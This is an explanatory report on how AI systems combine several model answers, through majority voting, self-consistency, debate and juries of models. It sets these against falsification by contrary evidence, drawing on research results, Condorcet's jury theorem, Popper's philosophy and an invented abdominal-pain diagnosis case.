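# Falsification versus agreement in AI reasoning systems: when one piece of evidence should overrule a majority

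## Two ways to settle a question: count the answers or test them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers when asked the same question twice. A system that collects several answers therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns several answers or judgements into one output. One common choice is the majority vote, which relies on agreement and returns the most frequent answer. Another design relies on falsification, a term from the philosophy of science for showing by observation that a claim is false. It treats every answer as a hypothesis, looks for evidence against it, and discards the answers that the evidence rules out. The two methods give different results when most of the answers agree but a single piece of evidence contradicts them.

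In an invented case, a woman has pain in her lower abdomen, and nine AI agents, each a language model working alone, read her notes. Six answer ectopic pregnancy, in which a fertilised egg implants outside the uterus, and three answer appendicitis. A sensitive blood test for hCG, the hormone that marks pregnancy, then comes back negative. A majority vote still returns ectopic pregnancy, but a system built to test hypotheses rejects it, and would do so even if all nine agents had chosen it.

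The medicine behind the example is ordinary. Doctors generally take a negative blood measurement as enough to exclude an ongoing ectopic pregnancy, according to Al-Dhaheri and Al-Kholani (2026), in *Chronic tubal ectopic pregnancy with undetectable serum β-hCG*, though their own paper describes a rare exception. Among 519 diagnosed ectopic pregnancies at one American hospital, the lowest hCG level that Eisaman, Brown and Geyer (2024), in *Relationship of Beta-Human Chorionic Gonadotropin to Ectopic Pregnancy Detection and Size*, found was 9 mIU/mL, when a typical cut-off for a negative result is 5. (A woman whose negative test had closed the matter would never have entered that series, so it cannot show that lower levels don't occur.)

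### Where the several answers come from

The nine agents could be nine runs of one model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. Researchers already knew that a model does better on arithmetic and logic if it writes out its reasoning before answering. They usually had the model take the most probable next piece of text at every step, which yields one line of reasoning and one answer. Wang and colleagues instead let the model choose at random among probable continuations, so that each run reasoned a little differently, and then counted only the final answers. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more than mistaken ones do.

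Majority voting worked well on the models of the time. With 40 runs per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that run, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%. The weights made little difference because the model assigned similar probabilities to good and bad runs. The method requires answers that a program can recognise as the same, such as numbers or disease names. For an essay or a treatment plan, someone first has to define what counts as agreement.

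With enough runs, a majority vote finds the answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, adding runs makes the vote more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens to two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single run, a vote over 64 runs lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both, because the chance of a right answer rose greatly on a few questions. Stronger models have less to gain from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on modern models the improvement levels off after a few runs and sometimes reverses.

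In multi-agent debate, agents can influence one another's answers before anyone counts them. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question separately. They then showed each copy the others' responses and asked it to update its answer, repeating this over several rounds. In one example, the copies had to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy reached 225 by guessing, while another calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading that solution, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

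Debate among three copies over two rounds scored 81.8% on arithmetic, against 69.0% for a majority vote among three. On grade-school problems it scored 85.0% against 81.0%, but the margins of error overlap. Debate also takes more computation than the vote. Du and colleagues saw groups reach the right answer even when every copy started out wrong, which a vote over the opening answers could not have done. But they also found the models rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

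Later work has made it less clear what debate adds. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) starts from an observation by Choi and colleagues (2025) that majority voting alone can match a full debate. There is also no single agreed procedure for debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found that some versions require the agents to reach consensus, some do not, and some appoint a judge. Most of the field had settled on ending the debate with a vote, the aggregation rule that debate seems to replace, more by convention than through systematic comparison.

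A panel may also consist of different models, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and it need not vote. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which three models from three companies answer a research question separately. A fourth model sorts their claims, agreements and conflicts into a written analysis, then, in a second run, uses the analysis to write the final answer. Its instructions include a warning that agreement among the candidate answers does not by itself establish truth. These methods have moved from research into ordinary use. Bahuguna describes self-consistency as one of the most common ways to apply extra computation to reasoning, and Microsoft offers early-access customers a "Model Council" that puts one question to a GPT model and a Claude model and summarises where they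 agree and diverge.

None of these methods requires new information about the woman with abdominal pain. Nine runs produce nine readings of the same notes. In a debate, the agents exchange their readings, and Wu and colleagues' panel worked without search or other tools. A designer can give the agents tools and let them order a blood test, but that decision is separate from how to combine their answers.

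### What to look for, how to weigh it, when to reject

A designer has to decide what evidence the system looks for, how much weight to give it, and what it takes to reject an answer. Arguments about voting and falsification often treat these three decisions as one.

The search for evidence comes first, because combining nine opinions cannot make up for an hCG test that nobody ordered. *Gynaecological Causes of Acute Pelvic Pain*, an imaging review, calls this blood test mandatory for women of childbearing age with such pain. *The SHARP Exam* (Halperin, Winkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes five ultrasound questions for young women with pain on the lower right side: whether there is a structure wider than 5 cm where the right ovary should be, whether the right kidney is swollen, whether there is a blind-ended tube thicker than 6 mm at the sorest point, whether there is free fluid near the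 liver, and whether there is a pregnancy inside the uterus. The answers help separate the candidate diagnoses because they provide discriminating evidence, meaning findings much more probable under one competing hypothesis than under another. The pain itself is poor evidence of this kind, however many times it is recorded, because ectopic pregnancy and appendicitis both cause it.

A system also has to judge how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. A urine strip and a blood test detect the same hormone, but a negative blood test is stronger evidence against pregnancy. *A Ruptured Ectopic Pregnancy Presenting with a Negative Urine Pregnancy Test* (Sheele, Bernstein and Counselman, 2016) explains that the urine test generally turns positive only at a blood level of about 25 mIU/mL. The paper describes a patient with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy whose urine test was negative and whose blood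 level was 10 mIU/mL. A system that records both tests simply as "pregnancy test negative" has the right kind of evidence but weighs it badly. The evidence can also be weighed badly if the designer gives the blood result to the nine agents and takes another vote. Each agent will then decide for itself how much the result matters, and if five of them dismiss it, the majority can still choose the wrong answer.

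Rules also differ in how much it takes to reject an answer. Under a majority vote, an answer loses only if another is more popular. At the other extreme, a veto rule rejects an answer after a single objection or contrary finding. Suppose a designer applies a veto rule to the nine agents and treats each vote for one diagnosis as an objection to the other. Ectopic pregnancy has three objections and appendicitis has six, so the rule rejects both. The system then has to abstain, either by giving no verdict or by passing the case to a person. A more sensible rule might let a negative blood test reject ectopic pregnancy but ignore mere disagreement.

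These choices are independent. A system can search hard for contrary evidence and still require a lot of it before dropping an answer, while another may never order a test and yet drop an answer at the first objection. Calling both "falsificationist" hides the difference that matters to the patient.

### A dissenting vote is not a contrary finding

The three votes for appendicitis and the negative blood test both count against ectopic pregnancy, but they are different kinds of evidence. A vote reports an agent's conclusion, and if the three dissenting agents read the same notes as the other six, their votes add no new fact about the woman. The blood test does, because it would very probably have been positive if she had an ongoing ectopic pregnancy. The agents' opinions may still help show what the notes support, but any value they have as evidence comes from the notes.

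Split votes are also normal for a reliable panel. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of $n$ independent advisers is right with probability $p$. The probability that they all agree is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For nine advisers who are each right 70% of the time, this is about 4%, so at least one dissents about 96% of the time, while the majority is right about 90% of the time. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, shows that for any accuracy below 80%, visible dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. Dissent alone is therefore weak evidence that the majority is wrong.

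A majority vote can go wrong when a dissenter knows something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of this. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have decided the matter for the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models tested in only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so the evidence was sufficient, but most of the groups failed to bring what individual agents knew into the decision. One agent has only a quarter of the votes, but a fact it knows could outweigh the other three if the agent states it and the others take it into account.

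In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) distinguish tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test run can filter out wrong answers, from questions where the models' answers are the only evidence. They found that on the second kind of question, more votes increased consensus but did not reliably produce more correct answers. They attribute this to correlated errors, meaning that several judges tend to get the same questions wrong, often with the same wrong answer.

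### What rejection leaves open, and the two ways to be wrong

Ruling out ectopic pregnancy does not show that the woman has appendicitis. Halperin and colleagues' list also includes a twisted ovary and a kidney stone, and none of the nine agents named either. The negative test makes every remaining explanation somewhat more probable, including those that nobody has proposed. A system that simply removed the six votes for ectopic pregnancy and counted again would return appendicitis by three votes to none, a result that looks unanimous even though the system has not examined the appendix. Elimination proves the last remaining answer only if the original list was complete and every rejection was sound.

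A test can wrongly reject a correct answer. *A case of ectopic pregnancy with a negative urine pregnancy test* (Aoki, Yasue and colleagues, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with severe abdominal pain whose doctors ruled out pregnancy because her urine test was negative. They operated for a suspected bleeding ovary, but the final diagnosis was ectopic pregnancy. The more sensitive blood test can also mislead, though rarely. Al-Dhaheri and Al-Kholani's patient had a negative blood test and a mass that looked like an ovarian cyst on scans. After surgery, the pathologist found the remains of an old ectopic pregnancy, whose tissue had probably degenerated too far to produce detectable levels of the pregnancy hormone.

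A false rejection is a right answer that the system throws out. If the woman in the example has an ectopic pregnancy, a system that rules it out because of her blood test commits a false rejection. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the system lets through. If she has appendicitis, the majority vote for ectopic pregnancy is a false acceptance, and because the vote returns only one diagnosis, it also throws out the right one. A system that abstains avoids false acceptance, but someone still has to diagnose her.

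Research papers often report such errors as "false positives" and "false negatives", but different papers use these terms in opposite senses. If "positive" means that an answer passed the check, a false positive is a wrong answer that passed. If it means that a checker (a model or program that examines a proposed answer and reports whether it found an error) flagged the answer, a false positive is a right answer that was flagged. This report converts all such figures to false acceptance and false rejection.

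## When agreement is evidence

The best argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, which dates from 1785. Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. He assumed that every member has the same probability $p$ of voting for the right answer, that $p$ is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any single member. Larger groups are right more often than smaller ones (if the number of members is odd, so that no vote ends in a tie), and the probability of a right majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

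The earlier figure of about 90% for nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time is an instance of the theorem. It adds up every case in which at least five of them are right:

$$P(\text{right majority}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{\,9-k} \approx 0.90$$

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. Exactly five are right 17.2% of the time, six 26.7%, seven 26.7%, eight 15.6% and all nine 4.0%. A majority of three such judges would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five 98%. A designer can therefore gain accuracy by combining mediocre models, without knowing which is best or having a way to check the answer.

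### How accurate the judges are, and how they go wrong

When independent judges are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. For example, nine judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time. This can happen even when a model's average score is good, because its accuracy varies from question to question. Voting hurt Bahuguna's two models on most of their science questions.

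Voting can still work when a question has many possible answers. Suppose the judges who are right 40% of the time have to calculate a number, and those who get it wrong all give different numbers. Two right answers are then enough to win, and the group returns the right one 93% of the time. If the mistaken judges all give the same wrong number, the figure drops back to 27%, even though the judges are just as accurate. Whether wrong answers coincide explains much of the apparently conflicting evidence about voting among AI models.

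### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

Independence is the premise that language models violate most plainly, because they learn from overlapping text by similar methods. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact cost for two judges who assess the same false claims. If the judges wrongly accept such claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

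$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors don't help predict the other's. If two such judges each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept 1% of them, so the second judge would catch 90% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.4, both accept 4.6% of false claims, and the second judge catches only about half of the first one's errors.

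For a larger panel, the same loss can be expressed as an effective number of votes. Averaging $k$ independent judgements divides their random variation by $k$. If the errors of each pair of judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, averaging divides the variation only by

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

This is the number of independent judges who would achieve the same reduction. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in one household or village tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of independent respondents.

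Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the choice of most of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

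The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, allowing for some questions being harder for everyone. Their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentence questions, the real panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, except for one that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

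Agreement among the nine judges was still informative. They were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 290 of those (90.9%). When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. A unanimous answer therefore deserved more trust than a contested one, but far less than the theorem implies. Of the unanimous answers, 9.1% were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on questions where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed.

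Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in these studies. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each came from two different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each company was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the original nine. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In their formula, joint acceptance also depends on each judge's own error rate, which explains these results. A more accurate second judge can therefore help more than one that differs more from the first.

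Kohli also had the judges reason step by step before answering, but the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Letting judges read one another's answers can make them even less independent, since some will conform.

### How unanimity can lower confidence

A rare fault may also affect every member of a panel at once. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true* that a long run of agreement can then become evidence of the fault. In one of their examples, a Roman clay pot found in Britain is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test looks for a trace element in British clay and gives the right result 70% of the time. However, 1% of all pots come from workshops that added the element during manufacture. Those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made, and half of them are British.

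After $n$ positive tests in a row, the probability that the pot is British is

$$\frac{0.495 \times 0.7^{n} + 0.005 \times 0.9^{n}}{0.495 \times 0.7^{n} + 0.495 \times 0.3^{n} + 0.01 \times 0.9^{n}}$$

The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests, then falls to 92% after nine and 62% after twenty, approaching 50% as the run continues. Without the treated pots, it would be 99.95% after nine positive tests. Because the test is unreliable, an ordinary British pot tests positive nine times in a row only 4% of the time, whereas a treated pot does so 39% of the time. A longer run of positive results therefore makes it more likely that the pot is one of the rare treated ones, whose origin the test can't indicate.

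The same calculation applies to nine AI judges that are each right 70% of the time, if there is a 1% chance that something in the notes they all read pushes them towards one answer regardless of the truth. Gunn and colleagues point to a much older version of the idea in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which acquitted a defendant if its judges voted unanimously for death.

Unanimity lowers confidence in this way only if it would be unusual among sound judges. Nine independent judges who are each right 95% of the time all agree on the right answer 63% of the time, so their agreement is not suspicious. Kohli's panel was unanimous on almost a third of the questions, and its unanimous answers were its most reliable. More generally, a shared fault limits what agreement can establish. In Gunn and colleagues' model of a police line-up, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent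 before any witness speaks. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up itself points witnesses to the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

### Voting when nothing checks the answer

If simple voting fails, a better rule for combining the same answers might still find the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and applied five rules. These included taking the majority vote, choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence, and weighting votes either by confidence or by how popular the model expected its answer to be.

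The fifth rule, called "surprisingly popular", picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the other 20% know that it is Harrisburg. The mistaken voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while the rest expect most people to get it wrong. On average, the voters might predict 92% support for Philadelphia. It gets only 80%, so the rule chooses Harrisburg. The method depends on a minority that knows the truth and anticipates the majority's mistake.

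None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer. The questions covered general knowledge, common sense, expert subjects and forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. On the forecasts, every rule did about as well as tossing a coin. On the expert questions, the individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time. That is well below a coin toss, so Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect a vote to help.

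The test sets were small, with 35 expert questions and 100 questions of each other kind. On general knowledge, one model's majority vote scored 79.9%, compared with 74.0% for its average single answer, but the 95% confidence interval for the vote ran from 72% to 88%. The experiment is good evidence against a large and dependable gain, but it could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. These prompts have no right answer, so shared knowledge could not produce agreement. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain, by up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Models that know nothing about a question may therefore guess alike, and someone who only counts votes can't tell this from agreement based on shared knowledge.

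The paper also appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its lay summary suggests that agreement may still be useful as a warning that a question needs extra checking. Kohli's results don't support using agreement alone this way, because that panel erred more often on questions where its judges disagreed.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge when the judges differ widely in ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, the weakest scored 57.7%, and a majority vote among all 15 scored 84.3%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

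At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the four-option questions. Manrique and colleagues infer that the models collectively "know" the answer, though no rule can recover it without outside help. But the figure is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because 15 programs guessing independently at random would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

Voting also did better than the comparison with the best model suggests. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average. Someone who knows which model is best for Colombian law should use that model alone, but anyone who doesn't would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

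### Why a panel can still beat trained checkers

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) got much better results from agreement. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Then each member of a four-model panel solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or the other members' work. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B and three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). The system returned the candidate whose answer the most panel members had reached. Liu compared this method with self-consistency and with four trained verifiers, which are models that learned to score solutions from labelled examples.

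On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the panel chose a correct solution 96.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% to 95.6% for the trained verifiers. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the panel scored 35.9% and the verifiers 26.8% to 32.3%. In both cases, its lead over the best verifier could be due to chance. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, the panel tied with the best verifier at 56.7%, which was 20 points above self-consistency and the highest score possible with those candidate solutions. Overall, the panel matched the strongest trained verifier and beat most of the others, without labelled training data.

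Independence does not explain the success, since errors by models from different families had an average correlation of 0.47 in Liu's tests, higher than the 0.391 in Kohli's panel. By the formula for effective votes, four judges with a correlation of 0.47 count as only about 1.7 independent votes. But the formula measures only how often judges fail on the same question, not how often they give the same wrong answer. A competition problem can have almost any number as its answer, so models that all fail on it usually give different wrong answers, and the right answer can win with few votes. Kohli's test, by contrast, had only two wrong options.

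Liu turns this into a formula for the errors that no amount of agreement can reveal. Let $q$ be the probability that all $M$ judges are wrong, and let $s$ be the probability that a mistaken judge gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give. The panel is then unanimously wrong with probability

$$q \times s^{M}$$

If four judges all fail on the same 30% of the questions, they agree on a wrong answer 1.9% of the time when $s$ is 0.5, and 19.7% of the time when $s$ is 0.9. Liu's panel was unanimously wrong on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems and on none of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The rate was 3.0% on the science questions and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question.

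The 3.0% on science amounted to six questions. Two turned out to be grading mistakes, but the other four were real errors, and each came from a habit the models shared. In one, all four models gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. A fifth model with the same habit would have added another vote for the wrong answer.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that wrong answers in mathematics cluster more than this suggests. On a similar set of problems, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses. However, they looked only at problems where a wrong answer had won the vote, which selects for cases where errors coincide.

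The studies also use different baselines. Kohli and Manrique and colleagues compare the vote with the best single model, while Liu compares it with repeated answers from one model and with trained verifiers. Liu acknowledges that a panel does not beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. When the members were equally accurate, mixing models added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024 but close to zero on AIME 2025 and the science questions.

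A system can learn from labelled examples when to believe which model. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a separate program on the pattern of agreement among three small models, other features of their answers, and each model's track record. On 800 test questions, the program beat the majority vote by 8.1 points and the best single model by 4.6. That is a larger gain than Kohli found from weighting votes by accuracy, but Kallem's program used far more information than the votes alone.

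### When every judge accepts the same false claim

Many systems accept a claim if the judges agree, and send it to a person or a slower check if they don't. Such a system cannot catch a false claim that every judge accepts. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens. They took true statements with known supporting evidence and made false versions by changing a number or swapping a name. Three small models then judged the statements without looking anything up.

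Zhou and Lin first excluded the false statements that even a stronger model, GPT-4o, failed to detect. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the remaining statements with a changed number, which is 3.13 times the rate that independent errors would produce. All three accepted 3.1% of those with a swapped name, or 18.13 times the independent rate. Despite the larger multiple, this was still fairly rare, because independent judges would almost never have accepted the same swapped name.

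They then gave the same three judges a trusted reference text for each statement, and unanimous false acceptance fell to zero in both groups. On 190 false scientific claims, it fell from ten cases to none when the judges could read the abstract of a relevant paper. The judges and the aggregation rule were the same, so the improvement came from the new evidence. The altered statements were a favourable test because the reference text directly contradicted the changed detail.

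Looking up references takes time and money, so Zhou and Lin also tried supplying them only for claims that the majority had accepted from memory. For the changed numbers, this cut false acceptance from 42.7% to zero. False rejection stayed at 42%, because the judges had also rejected many true statements from memory and the system never reconsidered them. With references for every statement, both error rates were zero. In a harder test on scientific claims, a simple search tool replaced the trusted references and supplied poor evidence. False acceptance still fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but false rejection rose from about 40% to 67%.

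### Training a model on its own majority

Majority answers can also be used to train a model. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without giving it the answers. The model answers a question 64 times, and a program treats the most frequent answer as correct. Responses that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

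The score of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions with four options, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although the other five models in the main comparison improved by 1.2 to 4.9 points. After training, a model's single answers could be more accurate than majority votes from the original model, because the votes improve along with the model. Training on a wrong majority answer can also help, since all the other wrong answers still get no reward.

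But the method cannot detect when the majority is wrong. As *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a popular wrong answer earns the reward, so the model gives it more often, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems as three models were trained. Only 0.7% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse at 21.6%. Most of the improvement in average scores came from problems the models could already solve some of the time and learned to solve more reliably.

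The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of the problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three, but only 0.8% did for Qwen3-4B, whose majority answer was already right on most of them. On the problems the Llama model ended up failing, the right answer had won about 58% of the early votes, but it won almost none by the last third of training. The model's overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which hid these losses.

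Lin and colleagues found that the rate at which the majority answer changes between rounds can warn of a fall in accuracy, without an answer key. The rate is high while several answers compete and drops when one takes over, before accuracy falls. Their remedy reduces the reward while the majority is unstable and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on questions where one answer came to dominate after competing with others. For the Llama model, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

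These measures preserve a correct minority answer for longer, but they cannot identify it as correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead checks answers with an external tool before assigning the reward, so the check can replace a popular wrong answer with one that has fewer votes.

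## When a contrary observation refutes a hypothesis

An outside check can overrule a popular answer because a contradiction can refute a general claim, while agreement cannot prove one. Karl Popper built a theory of scientific method on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), first published in German in 1934.

### Why one counterexample can outweigh a thousand instances

Take the claim that all ravens are black. The argument from agreement goes like this:

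1. The first raven anyone observed was black.
2. So was every other raven up to the thousandth.
3. Therefore all ravens are black.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Both premises could be true and the next raven could still be white, and a million more black ravens would leave the same gap. The argument from a counterexample has a different form:

1. If all ravens are black, then this raven is black.
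2. This raven is not black.
3. Therefore not all ravens are black.

Logicians call this *modus tollens*. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, however many black ravens people have seen.

The asymmetry holds for claims about every case of some kind, such as "This program sorts every list correctly." A thousand passed tests don't prove that claim, but one badly sorted list refutes it. The asymmetry is reversed for the claim "This program has a bug," which one failure proves and no number of passed tests refutes.

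A diagnosis such as "This woman has an ectopic pregnancy" concerns one person, and a surgeon who finds the pregnancy in her fallopian tube has confirmed it. Popper allowed that a statement about a single case can also be a hypothesis, because it leads to predictions when combined with general laws. Here the law would be that an ectopic pregnancy produces measurable hCG in the blood. That law has exceptions, which weakens the argument to this: if she has an ectopic pregnancy, her test will very probably be positive; her test is negative; therefore she probably doesn't have one.

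That argument is no longer valid as it stands. A ticket in a fair lottery will very probably lose, yet a winning ticket is no sign that someone rigged the draw. The negative test counts against ectopic pregnancy because a negative result is much more probable if something else is causing her pain. The test can still outweigh six votes, but as strong evidence rather than proof.

### What a failed prediction leaves undecided

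Even a law without exceptions predicts nothing by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the classic statement of this problem to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it from physics to knowledge in general, and it usually carries both names. Written out in full, the argument from the blood test has more premises than it seemed to:

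1. If the woman has an ectopic pregnancy, and the blood sample is hers, and the analyser works, and the tissue is still releasing hCG, then the test will be positive.
2. The test is not positive.
3. Therefore at least one of those four things is false.

Apart from the diagnosis, each item in the first premise is an auxiliary assumption, something other than the hypothesis that must also hold for the prediction to follow. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A_1$ to $A_k$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $O$ is the predicted observation, then

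$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_k) \rightarrow O, \quad \neg O, \quad \text{therefore} \quad \neg(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_k)$$

The logic is as strict as it was for the ravens, but it now refutes the set of assumptions as a whole. After a failed prediction, we may not know which assumption to give up, a problem that *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls "holist underdetermination." In the rare case that Al-Dhaheri and Al-Kholani described, the woman did have an ectopic pregnancy, and the false assumption was that the tissue still released enough hormone to measure.

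Popper had already accepted this point in his statement of *modus tollens*. He wrote that a failed prediction falsifies the theory together with the particular conditions assumed in the test, and does not single out any one statement. He added in a note that often only the investigator's "scientific instinct" suggests which part to change. He described one case in which the blame is easier to place, where scientists add a new hypothesis to a body of theory that keeps passing its tests. If a fresh prediction from the new hypothesis fails, they may reasonably blame that hypothesis.

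In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Larry Laudan attributes to Quine the view that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may". Laudan replies that what logic allows may still be unreasonable. For example, a doctor whose diagnosis is contradicted by a negative blood test can always suppose that the laboratory mixed up two samples. But if she sends a fresh sample to another laboratory and that test is negative too, the excuse loses most of its force. Checking the auxiliary assumptions one at a time cannot provide certainty, but it leaves fewer places where the error could be.

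Popper conceded that, as a matter of logic, "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". In a note to the English edition, he complained that readers had constantly taken him to believe the opposite. He proposed that scientists should decide in advance not to rescue a threatened theory by quietly changing a definition, inventing an untestable excuse or dismissing the experimenter as incompetent. Falsification in his sense therefore requires both an argument and a commitment to act on it.

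An AI system should therefore report a contrary finding with a list of whatever else had to be true for it to count. "hCG negative" is less useful than "hCG negative, blood sample, patient's name confirmed, one measurement", because the longer version lets a checker or a person see what to examine before rejecting the answer.

### Popper's limits on the veto

A veto rule that acts on the first contrary report has less support in Popper's work than the word "falsification" suggests. He wrote that a single "basic statement," a report that an observable event occurred at a particular place and time, is not enough to falsify a theory. Even several "stray" ones would rarely lead scientists to give it up. In his view, scientists should count a theory as falsified only when they discover a reproducible effect that contradicts it, and a more modest hypothesis describing that effect has passed its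 own tests.

Popper's example of a stray result came from the physics of light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for a change in the speed of light due to the Earth's motion through space, and had not found the change that the theory of the time predicted. Dayton Miller, who had earlier confirmed their result, then reported a positive effect on Mount Wilson in California between 1921 and 1926. Nobody else found the effect in later tests, and physicists attributed Miller's measurements to errors whose source was still unknown when Popper wrote.

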